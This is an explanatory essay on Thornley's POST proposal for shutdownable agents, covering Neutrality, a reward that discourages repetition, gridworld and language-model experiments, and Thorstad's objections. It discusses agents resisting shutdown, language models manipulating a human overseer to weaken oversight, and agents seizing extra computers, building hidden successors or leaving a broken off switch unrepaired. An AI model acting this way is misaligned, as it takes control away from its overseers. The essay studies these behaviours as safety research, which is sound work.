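Attainable utility preservation treats shutdown as one change among many. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, addresses shutdown directly by proposing to train agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is the sequence of the agent's states and actions up to shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many such pairs. Thornley defines preferences by behavior, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

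Leaving the time of shutdown out of an ordinary utility function is not enough to stop an agent from caring about the length of a trajectory. An agent whose utility function counts only paperclips still prefers a long trajectory with nine paperclips to a short one with five. Length matters to this agent because it affects the number of paperclips.

Designers could instead give the short and long trajectories equal utility. But if the long trajectory then improves by one paperclip, the agent prefers it and may resist shutdown. If the short one improves, the agent may try to shut itself down. Theorems by Soares and colleagues and by Thornley generalize this problem, showing that under fairly mild conditions, an agent with complete preferences will rarely lack a preference about when it shuts down.

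A POST agent avoids the problem because its preferences are incomplete, like those of the person choosing between the egg and the album. It prefers a long trajectory with six paperclips to a long one with five, but it has no preference between either of these and a short trajectory with five.

The design therefore keeps length in the feature map and uses it to sort trajectories into separate rankings. The agent never compares trajectories from different rankings.

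### From random choices to allowing shutdown

An agent that chooses randomly between short and long trajectories might also choose randomly whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that agents in the real world choose between lotteries, and that a competent agent gives every trajectory length a probability above zero, because no later evidence could raise a probability of zero. For such an agent, allowing and resisting shutdown therefore lead to the same possible lengths with different probabilities.

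Thornley then assumes that competent agents don't give anything up to shift probability between options they have no preference among. If an ice cream shop picks your flavor by spinning a wheel and you have no preference among the flavors, you won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Since a POST agent has no preference among lengths, it won't give anything up to make one length more likely than another. Thornley calls this condition Neutrality.

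In his example, an agent that wants only paperclips can give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

| Choice | Paperclips if it shuts down after one step | Paperclips if it shuts down after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

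An ordinary paperclip maximizer resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the choices separately for each length, finds that allowing shutdown is better at both lengths, and allows it. The agent's goal is as bad as before, so Thornley presents POST as a defense in case other attempts at alignment fail.

A stronger condition, Neutrality+, also covers choices that are better at one length and worse at another. The agent adds up its expected utilities for the different lengths and ignores how likely each length is. In the example, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. Such an agent behaves roughly like a person who is certain they cannot affect their chance of dying at any moment.

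### A reward that discourages repetition

Standard reinforcement learning can't be relied on to produce random choices, because a fully observed Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that isn't random. The training method therefore hides some information. The agent repeats the same environment many times without remembering its earlier runs, and it gets less reward for lengths it has already chosen often. On run i, a coin of value c gives the reward

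δ^(n − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here n is the number of earlier runs with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. Dividing by m, the most the agent could collect at the length it chose, makes the maximum reward the same for every length.

Suppose δ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one ten times in a row. On the next run, the first factor is 0.59 if it chooses the long one again and 1.69 if it switches. Alternating would do well, but the agent can't remember what it chose last. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proves that every policy that maximizes this reward over more than one run chooses the lengths with equal probability and collects as much as it can at whichever length it chooses.

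The experiments tested the reward on simple agents in small gridworlds. In the main example, an episode lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin the agent can reach is worth 2 without the button and 3 with it. Agents with an ordinary reward almost always pressed the button. Agents with the new reward pressed it about half the time, and collected the best coin they could reach whether or not they pressed it.

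The researchers scored neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 for a fixed choice. The new reward raised neutrality from 0.20 to 0.99. Usefulness, the share of available coins the agent collected given its chosen length, was 0.90, compared with 0.94 for ordinary agents.

In larger tasks, the best possible result at each length may be unknown. The researchers therefore dropped the division by m in another gridworld and varied the value of one coin while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality remained above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so the agent still chose the rarer length at least 11% of the time.

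### From gridworlds to language models

These first agents each trained in a single gridworld and used a table instead of a neural network. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 new ones. With two standard algorithms, neutrality was 0.75 and 0.77, compared with 0 for ordinary training. Usefulness was 0.74 with both, 11% and 18% higher than with ordinary training. Agents with an ordinary reward were more useful in the gridworlds they had trained in, so the researchers suspect random choices kept the other agents from fitting those gridworlds too closely.

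They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written descriptions of similar choices. In a separate test, the model could increase its expected reward by influencing a human overseer in a way that weakened oversight. A model with ordinary training did this in 91% of cases, and one with the new training did it in 47%. This is a large drop, but a model that had only learned to choose at random would score about the same.

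A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes a better test, using two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In training, the models chose between a better and a worse result at each of two lengths. In the new test, they could accept lower scores to change the probability of each length. For example, a speech might score 4 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late, with a 40% chance that it comes late. The model can raise that chance to 70% by spending time on the shutdown process, but the scores then fall to 3 and 8. This raises the expected score from 6.0 to 6.5, but a neutral agent declines because the result is worse at both lengths.

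| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing the longer trajectory in the original task | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Share of prompts where paying is the most likely choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

Random choice alone would have moved the probability of paying toward 50%, but for both models it ended well below that. The models had therefore learned something close to neutrality, which their training did not directly reward.

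But Neutrality requires an agent never to pay. A model that pays 30% of the time has about a 97% chance of paying at least once in ten independent opportunities. A model that always gives its most likely answer would almost never pay, so the protection depends partly on how people sample the model's answers.

### Whether neutrality holds in new situations

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that robust neutrality may be as hard to train as robust alignment, in which case it would be a poor backup. They reply that neutrality is simpler. Trainers can easily observe how long a trajectory lasted, so they can reward the right behavior accurately, and simple rules probably generalize better than complicated human preferences. They have not yet tested this by comparing neutrality training with other safety training.

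The control tests for the two larger models give mixed evidence. Qwen favored changing the shutdown probabilities when doing so improved its score at each length, had almost no preference when it left the score unchanged, and leaned against it when it lowered the score. Llama tended not to change the probabilities even when doing so improved its score at each length. It may have learned not to interfere with shutdown, rather than to ignore when shutdown comes. This mistake may be harmless for safety, but it shows that two models with the same training can generalize even a simple feature differently.

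All these language-model tests used written questions with a few fixed answers. *ShutdownMod* (2026) aims to turn any trajectory into a shutdown evaluation, which should make it easier to test models during longer, more realistic tasks.

### What the agent gives up

Thorstad objects in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a POST agent can be much less useful than an ordinary one. If pressing a button gives an agent time to collect more coins, we would usually want the agent to press it. A POST agent in a gridworld presses it only half the time, no matter how many more coins it could collect. In the main 2024 gridworld, an agent that always presses the button can collect a coin worth 3, while one that presses it half the time gets 2.5 on average. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss because it compares the agent's result only with what the agent could have collected in an episode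 of the length it chose.

Thorstad compares such an agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will be better off not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail, but forgets that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley gives a similar case in which someone offers to protect your car for $10. Refusing is a mistake because you would rather pay and keep your windshield than save the money and lose the windshield. A POST agent has no such preference between trajectories of different lengths, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

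This answers the charge of irrationality, but not Thorstad's complaint about performance, which concerns what the users want. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful because they try to do well at every length. They also won't choose at random between lengths when every action leaves several possible. But if an empty battery counts as shutdown, a neutral robot won't interrupt its work to recharge unless recharging improves its results at some length. Its operators would have to keep it running themselves.

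Thorstad also doubts that the design is necessary. He gives the example of his dog, which drops things it finds on a walk when asked, even though it would like to eat them. An agent that cares about human preferences may likewise shut down on request even though it would otherwise prefer to continue. Thornley's proposal is for agents that turn out not to care enough about those preferences, so whether it is worth its drawbacks depends on how likely such agents are.

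### Other reasons to keep options

Neutrality removes one motive for resisting shutdown, the wish to change when it happens, but resisting can have other benefits. Suppose that in the paperclip example, resisting also involves seizing a second computer, which produces five more paperclips in the second step. Resisting then gives 0 paperclips at the shorter length and 7 at the longer one, while allowing shutdown still gives 1 and 3. The proof that the agent allows shutdown no longer applies, because it requires an option that allows shutdown and is at least as good as resisting at every length. Under Neutrality+, the agent resists, since resisting gives a total of 7 across the two lengths and allowing shutdown gives 4.

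If the agent could seize the computer without resisting shutdown, it would do that instead, because resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip. It would then be easy to switch off but would still have taken the computer. Attainable utility preservation might discourage this, provided that having a second computer changes how well the agent could achieve the method's auxiliary goals.

An agent could also build a successor. The length of a trajectory depends on when the agent itself shuts down, but the agent's goal may include paperclips that another machine makes afterwards. One reply is that building a capable successor would give the agent an alignment problem of its own. A neutral agent also wouldn't use resources to hide the project just to avoid an early shutdown, so people would be more likely to notice it. The agent might still hide the project if secrecy led to more paperclips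 at every trajectory length, for example by protecting the successor.

Neutrality also gives the agent no reason to repair a broken off switch if the repair means making fewer paperclips and only makes an early shutdown more likely. Thornley and colleagues criticize a different proposal for this weakness. That proposal keeps the utilities of shutdown and continued operation equal, which would give the agent no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. Thornley deliberately limits his own proposal to keeping agents from resisting shutdown, and leaves the repair of safety measures to the broader problem of corrigibility.
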